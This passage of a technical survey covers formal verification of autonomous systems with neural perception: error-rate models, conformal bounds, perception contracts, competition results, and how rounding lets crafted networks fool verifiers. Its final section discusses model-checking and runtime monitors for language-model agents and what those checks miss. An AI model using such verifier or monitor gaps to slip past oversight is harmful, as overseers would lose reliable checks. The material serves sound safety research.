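| goes on only if the prediction is "clear" and passes the check | 1.2% | 14.0 |

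The first controller violates the requirement that the robot avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9. The other two satisfy it, but neither is better in both respects, so the engineer has to choose between them. Such a set of best compromises is called a Pareto front. DeepDECS searched for it among controllers that wait with a certain probability after each kind of percept. It varied these probabilities in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 controllers without a check and 14,641 with one, and used PRISM to evaluate each one.

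A second check accepts a prediction only if no small change to the input would alter it. In the 2022 version, using both checks reduced the average distance between the Pareto front and the front for perfect perception from 0.20 to 0.11. Either check alone achieved most of that reduction, with a distance of 0.14 for the confidence check and 0.13 for the second check.

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, since the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is usually wrong helps, because the controller can do the opposite of what it indicates. The theorem assumes that the error rates are known. In practice, each check can double the number of matrices to fill from the same test data, which makes the estimates less certain.

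The researchers also ran the robot's controllers in their simulator, on journeys of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The results came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer, which is good evidence that the model represents the simulated robot correctly. However, the test data came from the same simulator, so the experiment could not test whether the error rates would hold in a real warehouse.

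### Keeping a driver attentive

The second case study concerns cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. A neural network uses eye movements, heart rate and other data to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller can turn on any combination of a light, a sound and a vibration. Over a 45-minute trip, it must keep the expected risk and the expected nuisance to the driver below fixed limits, and make both as small as possible.

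There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so the researchers used EvoChecker, a genetic algorithm that uses a model checker to evaluate each candidate. It ran for five hours on five processors. The distance from the front for perfect perception was 300 without checks, 48 with the confidence check, 78 with the robustness check and 41 with both. These distances are in units of risk and nuisance, so they are not comparable with the robot's. The confidence check helped more than the robustness check, whereas the opposite was true for the robot, which suggests that engineers have to measure the value of a check for each network.

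For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers as if the network were always right. In the driver study, none of these controllers met both limits. In the robot study, only two were expected to meet the requirement, and the actual results differed from those expected.

The checks took between 0.2 and 110 milliseconds per prediction. That is fast enough for monitoring a driver, since the relevant United Nations regulation allows 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unavailable, but 110 milliseconds could be too slow for a vehicle that must react at once.

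A DeepDECS controller reacts to the latest percept, the results of the checks and the parts of the system's state it can read directly. Unlike the pursuer, it has no belief about the true state. Calinescu and colleagues considered using a POMDP instead, but the available model checkers could not handle their combination of limits and objectives. A controller that remembered earlier percepts might do better, for instance by ignoring a single "inattentive" percept after a long series of "attentive" ones.

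DeepDECS guarantees the requirements only under conditions that the test data represent. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) presents a successor that computes a new controller during operation, using the error rates of an updated network.

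## Braking and taxiing when conditions change: making the error model trustworthy

The error rates of the taxiing aeroplane's network hold only for photographs like those in its test set. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call this condition "no distribution shift", meaning that the data a system meets in operation must follow the same distribution as the data used to build the model. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checks, and found that papers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception. Several groups have tried to weaken the assumption of no distribution shift, or at least to measure whether it holds.

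### One error model for each kind of light

TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright photographs but in only 54% of dark ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* therefore splits Boeing's photographs into a bright and a dark set, with a confusion matrix for each. A scenario is a stretch of 20 control cycles in one kind of light. For every state in which the aeroplane can enter a scenario, PRISM computes the probability *b* of a failure and the probabilities *A* of ending in each of the other states. Two scenarios in a row then fail with probability

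*b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂

because the aeroplane either fails in the first, or survives it and fails in the second from wherever the first one left it. Computing these numbers took 80 seconds for both kinds of light. After that, any sequence of scenarios needs only a few matrix multiplications.

The next table gives the highest failure probabilities for an aeroplane that starts near the centre line, heading straight, with probability at least 0.9:

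| First 20 cycles | Next 20 cycles | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| pooled | pooled | 30.7% |

The last row uses one confusion matrix for all photographs, as the original TaxiNet study did. This treats the light as if it were drawn at random for each photograph, so it can change several times during one taxi run. If half of all runs were bright throughout and half were dark, about 29% would fail, so the pooled figure is a reasonable estimate of the average. But it is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one, and Boeing could not tell from it that darkness is the problem.

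Often nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. The study's rule for this case needs a limit on where the aeroplane may be that still holds after every scenario. In the study's small example, a scenario fails with probability 0.2 from one of two states and 0.1 from the other. If neither state has a probability above 0.7 at the start, the scenario fails with probability at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. (The study gives 0.15, which is too low when the first state has probability 0.7.) If the system survives, neither state has a probability above 0.7 afterwards, so the same bound applies to the next scenario. The probability of failure within *k* scenarios is therefore at most 1 − 0.83ᵏ.

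For TaxiNet, the corresponding limit after k scenarios is 1 − 0.694ᵏ for any mixture of bright and dark scenarios. That is 52% after two and 84% after five, which is too high to be very useful. The limit can be lower than the 55.1% in the table because the rule requires a better starting position. In bright light alone, with a suitable start, the limit is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is less than 10% after ten scenarios.

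Conditions can include track layout as well as weather and light. The same study treats left turns, right turns and straights as conditions for a simulated model racing car with a laser scanner. From a good start, the probability of failure was at most 6.9% for four right turns in a row and 33.8% for four left turns, which favors racing this car clockwise.

These results cover one network and two sets of photographs, and the analysis uses the measured rates as exact values, with no confidence level. Someone also has to name every condition beforehand and collect data for it. TaxiNet's list does not include fog. It also leaves out dusk, because the method handles a switch from one condition to another but not a gradual change.

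### Intervals for an emergency brake

Splitting the photographs leaves fewer for each condition, which makes every rate less certain. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes this uncertainty in the model. In its example, a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a stationary obstacle and must stay more than 5 metres away from it. At every step, a detector either reports the obstacle or doesn't. The car can brake only when the detector reports the obstacle, and its distance and speed then determine whether it brakes fully, lightly or not at all.

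The model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The model checker, PRISM, can use any value in the range, and a different one at each step, so it returns the lowest and highest probabilities that the car stops in time.

The ranges have to cover two kinds of error. One comes from the limited number of images, and the other from sorting distances into bins, because the detector does not work equally well throughout a bin. In one experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the detector with a formula, so that they knew the true detection rate at every distance *d* in metres:

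*p*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(*d* − 35)))

At 30 metres this gives 62%, and at 40 metres 38%. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 500 of 1,000 test images from this bin. To have 95% confidence in ten bins together, we need 99.5% confidence in each, which gives a range of about 45.5% to 54.5% for this one. That range is right for the average over the bin but wrong at 31 metres, where the true rate is 60%. The method therefore fits a smooth (logistic) curve to all the data and widens the range on both sides by the amount the curve changes within the bin. Here that is 24.5 percentage points, so the range becomes 21% to 79%. Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so the range is wider to begin with.

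Cleaveland and colleagues then tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the model from 181,000 images collected during 500 slow approaches. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second, with the brake active. The car crashed in 330 of these runs, and the experiment tested whether the model would predict this rate. With the full method, PRISM's range agreed with the simulated crash rate for every bin width. Without the widening, the range agreed only for narrow bins, and when the model used single rates instead of ranges, its prediction never agreed.

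The guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the true probability of stopping in time lies within PRISM's range. The confidence level accounts for random variation in which images were collected, and the guarantee covers this detector in the environment the images came from. It also requires the smooth curve to change at least as much within each bin as the true rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their experiments and leave the theory for later. A detector that fails only in a narrow band of distances, perhaps because of a reflection, could violate this requirement.

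I think the ranges may be too narrow, because the formula for them treats the images as independent. The 181,000 images include about 360 from each approach, and consecutive images look much alike. Widening the ranges may have compensated for this in CARLA, but it isn't guaranteed to elsewhere.

### Checking the ranges in a new place

Suppose an engineer has such a model and wants to use the car in another city. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample of new data to compute the probability that the new city's error rates lie within the old ranges. The method starts with a uniform prior, which treats all possible rates as equally likely, and updates it with the new counts by Bayes' rule.

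If the old range for a detector's misses is 8% to 12%, different samples from the new city would give these results:

| New images | Misses | Probability that the new rate is within 8% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 96% |
| 1,000 | 190 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 20 | almost 0 |

The first row shows that a small sample gives little confidence even if nothing has changed. In the last row, the detector works better than before, yet the probability is still almost zero. A low value therefore means that the old proof does not apply, but the car may still be safe.

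The final guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. The model checker computes β from the old ranges, and the new data determine γ. The guarantee covers only that environment, and the engineer needs labelled data from it before deployment.

The method's weak point is how it combines the confidence values of many states into one. Peper and colleagues consider the lowest value too sensitive to states with little data, so they use the median. They report that it easily separates familiar environments from changed ones. That makes it useful as a warning signal, but the median can be high while almost half the states are far outside their ranges, and those could be the states just before a collision. Even the lowest value is too optimistic for the guarantee, which requires all states to be within their ranges at once. Their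 running example, a simulated car that must swing itself up a hill, has 1,073 combinations of position and speed. If each had a confidence of 99.9%, the confidence in all of them together would be 34%.

### Percepts from a set around the truth

An older approach uses no error rates. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues let the percept be anything within a set around the true value, and they derive the size of the set from the safety requirement.

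Hsieh and colleagues' main example is a car that uses a camera to keep to its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings, and further software computes the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. In each part of the state space, they fit a linear function to recorded percepts to correct for a systematic bias. They then find the largest ball of percepts, centred on the corrected value, for which the controller still acts correctly. CBMC, a program that checks C code, then proves that the car stays in its lane as long as every percept lies in its ball.

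The remaining step is to measure how often the network's percepts fall inside the ball of allowed percepts. In some conditions more than 90% of them did, but in parts of the state space the match was poor. Hsieh and colleagues blame their strict requirement that the car's tracking error never grow. If the car is 5 centimetres left of centre and parallel to the lane, a perception error of 6 centimetres can make it steer further left. This is harmless in a lane 4 metres wide, but it breaks the requirement, so the ball can't be larger than 5 centimetres there.

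The proof is certain, but only for an imaginary network that always stays within the balls. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the 90% as the probability that the car is safe, because that figure depends on how they sampled the positions and lighting.

### Error bounds for a whole run

If the size of the set comes from data instead, it can have a confidence level, usually obtained through conformal prediction. Suppose we record 19 runs of a car and note the largest perception error in each. If a 20th run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. There is therefore a 19/20, or 95%, probability that it is no larger than the largest of the first 19, whatever the shape of the distribution.

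A single error bound for the whole run is looser than necessary in most places if the network is inaccurate in only a few. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into regions and computes a bound for each. A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries. The regions share the permitted 5% of failures, so each bound must fail less often than a single bound would. With 1,500 recorded runs, a single bound would be the 1,426th smallest error, while with seven regions and equal shares, each bound is the 1,491st smallest, provided all runs pass through the region. A program called Verisig then computes, step by step, a set of states that contains every run whose errors stay within the bounds.

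Geng and colleagues tested this on the car that has to swing itself up a hill. Its network estimates the position from an image, and the researchers blurred the images. They compared the method with an earlier one whose bounds vary with time rather than position:

| Bounds | Total width of the sets over 90 steps | Test runs within the bounds | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 |
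| four regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 |
| seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| varying with time (best result) | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |

Narrower sets make it easier to prove that the car avoids something, but here they took five times as much computation. On a model racing car with a laser scanner, the gain was small. The new method proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the older method. That car always steers fully left or fully right, so whenever the percept could have either sign, Verisig must follow both possibilities as separate branches. It merges similar branches to limit their number. Raising the limit from 25 branches at a time to 100 increased the proven distance from 9 centimetres to 21, but also increased the computation time from 49 hours to 109.

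A new run is guaranteed to stay within the computed sets with probability at least 95% if its start and its perception errors come from the same distribution as the recorded runs. Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a distribution shift, but it is one only for the network, which was trained on sharp images. The recorded runs used for the bounds were blurred too, so the bounds account for this blur, but a different one would require new recordings.

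Conformal prediction counts whole runs, so mistakes within a run may depend on each other in any way. The aeroplane's Markov chain, by contrast, assumes that successive mistakes are independent.

### Correcting the percept on the road

The methods above leave the system unchanged, but *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) changes what the controller receives. It starts from a perception contract, which gives a set of allowed percepts for each true state. The network's percepts must always lie in this set (conformance), and any percept in the set must keep the system safe (correctness). The balls for the lane-keeping car were an early version of such a contract, with correctness proved but conformance only measured.

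On the road, the software has the percept but not the car's true state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. For each percept, a second network outputs a set of states that could have produced it. The software picks the riskiest of these and gives the controller the percept that a perfect sensor would output there. If the detector reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller acts as if it were 22.

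They tested this in CARLA on a car that follows another car and stays in its lane. Combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, only the nine scenarios in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

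The result depended strongly on the controller. The correction rescued 6 of 15 scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and all 15 with the third, although the cameras, networks and weather were the same. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to missing conformance, because the true state was not always among the proposed ones. In separate test data, the proposed states included the true one 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires 100%, so it does not cover the system they tested. The rescue of 33 out of 45 scenarios is a test result, obtained in deliberately bad weather.

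The theorem also requires that any action safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the less risky ones. That is reasonable for following distance, since braking as if the car ahead were 22 metres away does no harm if it is really 35 metres away. It is doubtful for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of its lane and the left edge looks slightly riskier, steering right is the wrong response when the car is actually near the right edge.

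### Several agents in the same fog

Each of these case studies has only one agent that perceives. With more than one, changing conditions cause a further error, because the same weather affects all of them. Suppose two robots approach the same fallen branch, and an accident happens only if both miss it. Each robot misses it 1% of the time in clear air and 19% in fog, and each kind of weather occurs half the time.

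On average, a robot misses the branch 10% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% for a joint miss. The true figure is

½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.19² = 1.81%

A miss by one robot makes fog 95% likely, which raises the other robot's probability of a miss from 10% to about 18%. Multiplying the average miss rates therefore underestimates how often the robots all miss together, and by a larger factor as the team grows. For five robots, this method gives one joint miss in 100,000, but the true figure is about one in 8,100.

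More data would not help, because a confidence interval computed from pooled images would narrow around 10%, and the estimated chance that both robots miss would approach 1%. The interval has to contain the separate miss rate for each kind of weather. A range of 1% to 19% for each robot gives at most a 3.61% chance that both miss, which is safe but twice the true figure.

Adding the weather to the model gives the exact answer. In PRISM, all robots can read one shared variable:

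```
[look1] fog=0 -> 0.99:(seen1'=1) + 0.01:(seen1'=0);
[look1] fog=1 -> 0.81:(seen1'=1) + 0.19:(seen1'=0);
// robot 2 likewise, with look2 and seen2
```

This only doubles the number of states. The model must draw `fog` once, at the start, and keep that value. If it redrew `fog` before every look, the computed probability that both robots miss the branch twice in a row would be 0.033% instead of 0.065%.

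Perception contracts avoid the problem because they contain no probabilities. If each robot's percept may be anything in its set, the proof covers the case in which all the robots' percepts are wrong at once. Miao and colleagues mention that other researchers have used contracts for aircraft flying in formation. Conformal prediction could also be extended to a team by recording joint runs and noting the largest error of any robot in each run.

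A shared weather variable is not enough if the robots' mistakes are linked for other reasons. For example, two copies of the same network may both miss a branch in any weather because it is the same colour as the road. The model then needs error rates for pairs of percepts, measured on images that both robots took at the same moment. For two aeroplanes, each with TaxiNet's 15 states and 15 percepts, the joint confusion matrix would have 225 × 225 = 50,625 entries.

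## What the tools accept and what a verdict is worth

The choice of tool depends mainly on whether the network can enter the model as weights, as a table of outputs or as error rates. The next table compares the main tools. Its fourth column gives the largest number of agents in the examples so far, except for ATL\*AS, whose example comes later.

| Tool | Form of the network | Logic | Agents | Answer | Availability |
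|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | table of percepts | CTL, ATL, knowledge | 2 robots (invented example) | yes or no | open source |
| ATL\*AS | table of percepts | ATL\* | 6 processes, no networks | states from which a group can succeed | public repository, 2025 |
| VENMAS | exact ReLU weights | bounded ATL\* | 2 pilots | yes or no, for a fixed number of steps | research prototype, needs Gurobi |
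| Code for agents with memory (2025) | exact or bounded recurrent weights | LTL | 4 landmark seekers | yes, no or unknown | research code, needs Gurobi |
| PRISM and Storm | error rates, or one query per state | PCTL | over 100, taking turns | probability | open source |
| PRISM-games | table of percepts | PCTL with coalitions | 3 cars, no networks | probability or reward, with a strategy | open source |
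| Neuro-symbolic prototypes | perception regions, or one query per state | discounted or finite-horizon rewards | 2 players | value or bounds, with a strategy | separate from PRISM-games |

Tools that take a network's weights as input are the least established. VENMAS took part in an earlier round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop systems, but not in 2026. Storm's developers, by contrast, published a new overview of their tool in 2026.

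ATL\*AS reads a subset of ISPL, the input language of MCMAS, so it can take a table of percepts as input in much the same way. ATL requires a group of agents in front of every temporal operator, whereas ATL\* can put several operators under one strategy. For example, ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ G (waiting → F ¬waiting) means that process P can ensure that it never waits forever. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli checked this property for processes that share a resource. With six processes and only 257 states, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds, while an extension of MCMAS for a more expressive logic took almost 17 hours. The extension was faster with two processes.

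ATL\* assumes that every agent knows the whole global state. If agents have limited information and unlimited memory, model checking ATL\* is undecidable. To work around this in a model of a cyberattack, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli restricted the defenders' actions. A defender may act on a server only if its suspicion of that server, computed from warning signs it has observed, is high enough. The smallest budget with which the defenders could win was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the formula for suspicion. A percept could restrict an agent's actions in the same way, but the agent would still choose among the permitted actions as if it knew the whole global state.

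### When rounding breaks a proof

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

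Solvers also allow small errors. By default, Gurobi accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. In the cart's ReLU encoding, δ = 0.00001 therefore counts as 0, and the constraint *x* ≤ *u*δ lets *x* reach 0.00005 when it should be 0. With a loose upper bound of *u* = 100, *x* could reach 0.001. Such tolerances mostly add runs that the real system doesn't have, and an analyst can detect those runs by replaying them.

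A false proof is harder to notice. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced some deliberately. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that relies on Gurobi, on networks that classify small images:

1. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it.
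3. They added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value until the network, running in the standard library PyTorch, misclassified the image.

The final image was still within the range the verifier had certified as safe. Different ways of computing the same network produced different rounding errors, so each needed its own search.

These failures occur very close to a decision boundary, which a system with a safety margin may never reach, but closed loops contain many such boundaries. If a collision adviser's two highest scores are almost equal, a rounding error can change "climb" to "descend", and the next second's state then differs by feet rather than millionths. One precaution is to over-approximate, as with the corridor's doubtful cells, by allowing either advisory in the model whenever the scores are closer than the largest possible rounding error.

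A malicious supplier can do more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier tested, including ones that account for their own rounding. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would prove a property of the ideal network, and the proof has to cover the network as the aircraft's hardware and software run it. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding error has a known limit.

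### The price of exactness

Software verifiers can also check the program that computes the network, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such problems. ESBMC settled 162 of them without a wrong verdict and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC settled 371 correctly but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. Exact verification at this level can take a lot of time and memory even for one run of a network.

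For MILPs, solvers with exact or guaranteed results exist, but Jia and Rinard wrote in 2020 that their performance was limited and that nobody had applied them to networks. An approach that takes less computation is to have a fast solver search with rounded numbers and produce a proof that a small program can check exactly. For example, to prove that the cart never perceives "near" at 3 metres, suppose that it does. Its ReLU output *x* must then be at least 1, by the encoding, and at most 0.5, by the definition of "near". Subtracting the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is impossible, and anyone can check this with fractions.

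A larger proof needs a contradiction of this kind for every case the solver distinguished, so it can become as long as the search. Checking a counterexample still takes only one run.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. For now, tools must provide evidence only when they report a violation. Earlier rounds allowed a small tolerance in the conditions a counterexample must satisfy, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output satisfies them only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still receives points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property.

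### Large networks once, small networks many times

VNN-COMP tests how well tools verify a single run of a network, usually for all inputs in a small range. The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the competition found no wrong answers in its results. Other tools were less reliable. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

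The largest network had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its problems involve changes to only one pixel. Difficulty depends on the question, the network's size and how it was trained. In a separate test of six much smaller image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. For the hardest network, it failed to settle 14%.

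One set of problems concerns an aeroplane that taxis using a camera and a neural network controller. A second network replaces the camera and generates an image from the aeroplane's position, its heading and two numbers that stand for the surroundings. Joining the two networks gives a single network that has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so a verifier can analyse it directly. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce, but the real camera may produce others.

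Progress on closed loops has been slower. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 systems with network controllers. None of these networks had more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers. The systems were the same as in 2025, and the tools settled essentially the same problems, although one tool had become several times faster.

CROWN-Reach, a version of α,β-CROWN for closed loops by the same developers, also took part. One problem involved a small drone whose controller has three layers of 64 units and acts 50 times in five seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes to complete the proof. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, took 33 seconds, and JuliaReach reached no verdict.

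The number of steps matters so much because loose bounds get looser at every step, as they did for the three-unit network in the lander section. A pole-balancing controller that acts every fiftieth of a second takes 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA did not prove that this controller works until each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40% of its width, which left less than 3% of the original starting states.

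The agents' choices add a second kind of growth. ARCH-COMP includes VerticalCAS with one adviser, and three tools settled ten-second encounters in less than half a second. But they fixed the pilot's response in advance, either to the middle acceleration or to the one that brings the aircraft closest together at that step. The second rule is a sensible guess at the worst case, but a different acceleration could lead to worse advice later. With the two pilots in VENMAS, the number of copies of the transition doubled at every step. A faster verifier for one network would speed up each copy but would not reduce the number of copies.

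The competition's new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. This lets users pose short closed-loop problems to the strongest single-network tools.

### Any number of identical agents

Even a fast tool can't check every team size one by one, because there are infinitely many. For teams of identical agents, there is sometimes a number, called a cutoff, such that checking all teams up to that size also determines the result for every larger team.

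Suppose robots queue at a narrow door and each needs two steps to pass through it. At every step, a light permits one waiting robot to enter, and the robot enters only if it perceives the door as free. With perfect perception, two robots are never in the doorway together. A third robot only makes the queue longer, so two is a cutoff for this property.

Kouvaros describes how to compute cutoffs. The problem is undecidable in general, and some systems have no cutoff. But he and Lomuscio showed that a cutoff can always be found for agents with programmed rules if all the agents act at the same moment, as in the corridor. Their tool MCMAS-P proved properties of robot swarms of any size, including algorithms for gathering in one place and for foraging. Related methods compute the share of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate.

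A perception network can invalidate a cutoff that is correct for the programmed rules. Suppose the network at the door works well in a small group but outputs "free" whenever four other waiting robots block the camera's view. Nothing goes wrong with up to five robots, but with six, one can be in the doorway while five wait, and the next robot with permission perceives a free door and drives in. Checking two robots would miss this, so the cutoff has to take the network into account.

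In 2023, Kouvaros listed systems with any number of neural-symbolic agents as future work. He, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell have since removed the limit on the number of agents in the extended abstract mentioned in the aircraft section, but they keep the limit on time. No general method can remove the time limit, because the problem is undecidable without it, even for one agent.

### What can be checked about language-model agents

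Many programs now call a language model at certain steps and follow fixed rules in between. A model checker can verify these rules if it treats the language model's reply as an arbitrary choice, as in the corridor section. Suppose a purchasing program has a language model choose a supplier, then waits for a manager's approval, and then pays. "No payment before approval" holds whatever the language model replies, because the program fixes the order. If the language model instead decides whether approval is needed, the checker finds a violation. Neither verdict covers whether the supplier is a sensible choice.

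In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose software that checks messages between negotiating language-model agents before delivering them. The proposal is for Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025. They write the rules of a negotiation, such as whose turn it is and when the negotiation ends, as constraints on messages. The software checks each message against these constraints and can repair it. They describe this as much lighter than model checking because it examines individual messages rather than all possible negotiations.

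Each of two language models was tested in 30 negotiations per condition. With structured rules, every negotiation ended in agreement. Without them, about 97% did with one model and 93% with the other, a difference of only one or two negotiations out of 30. The check also made the outcomes less variable. In a third task, three agents had to divide goods fairly, and they succeeded in only 4% of attempts.

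Their auction experiment shows that the rules do little to determine how a model bids. In this type of auction, bidding one's true valuation is provably the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 auctions. The other did so in only one, although its other bids were close to its valuation. Truthful and untruthful bids are both valid messages, so a format check can't distinguish them. The theorem describes what a rational bidder should do, but whether a particular language model does it has to be tested.

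A monitor can also follow a whole run as it happens. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluates temporal formulas directly on robots' camera images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures its distance from reference images. In one example, the gripper must not hold an object, so the distance from images of an empty gripper must stay below 0.409. The measured distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth image, after the robot has already grasped the object. Monitoring a language-model agent would have the same limitation, because a monitor checks only the current run, not the others that could have followed from the same start.

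To check all runs, a model would also need to include the agent's memory. Gross and colleagues queried language models separately for each state, with a complete description of that state and no memory of earlier queries. An agent that keeps its conversation can react differently to the same situation, so its private state has to include the conversation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 1,000 pieces.
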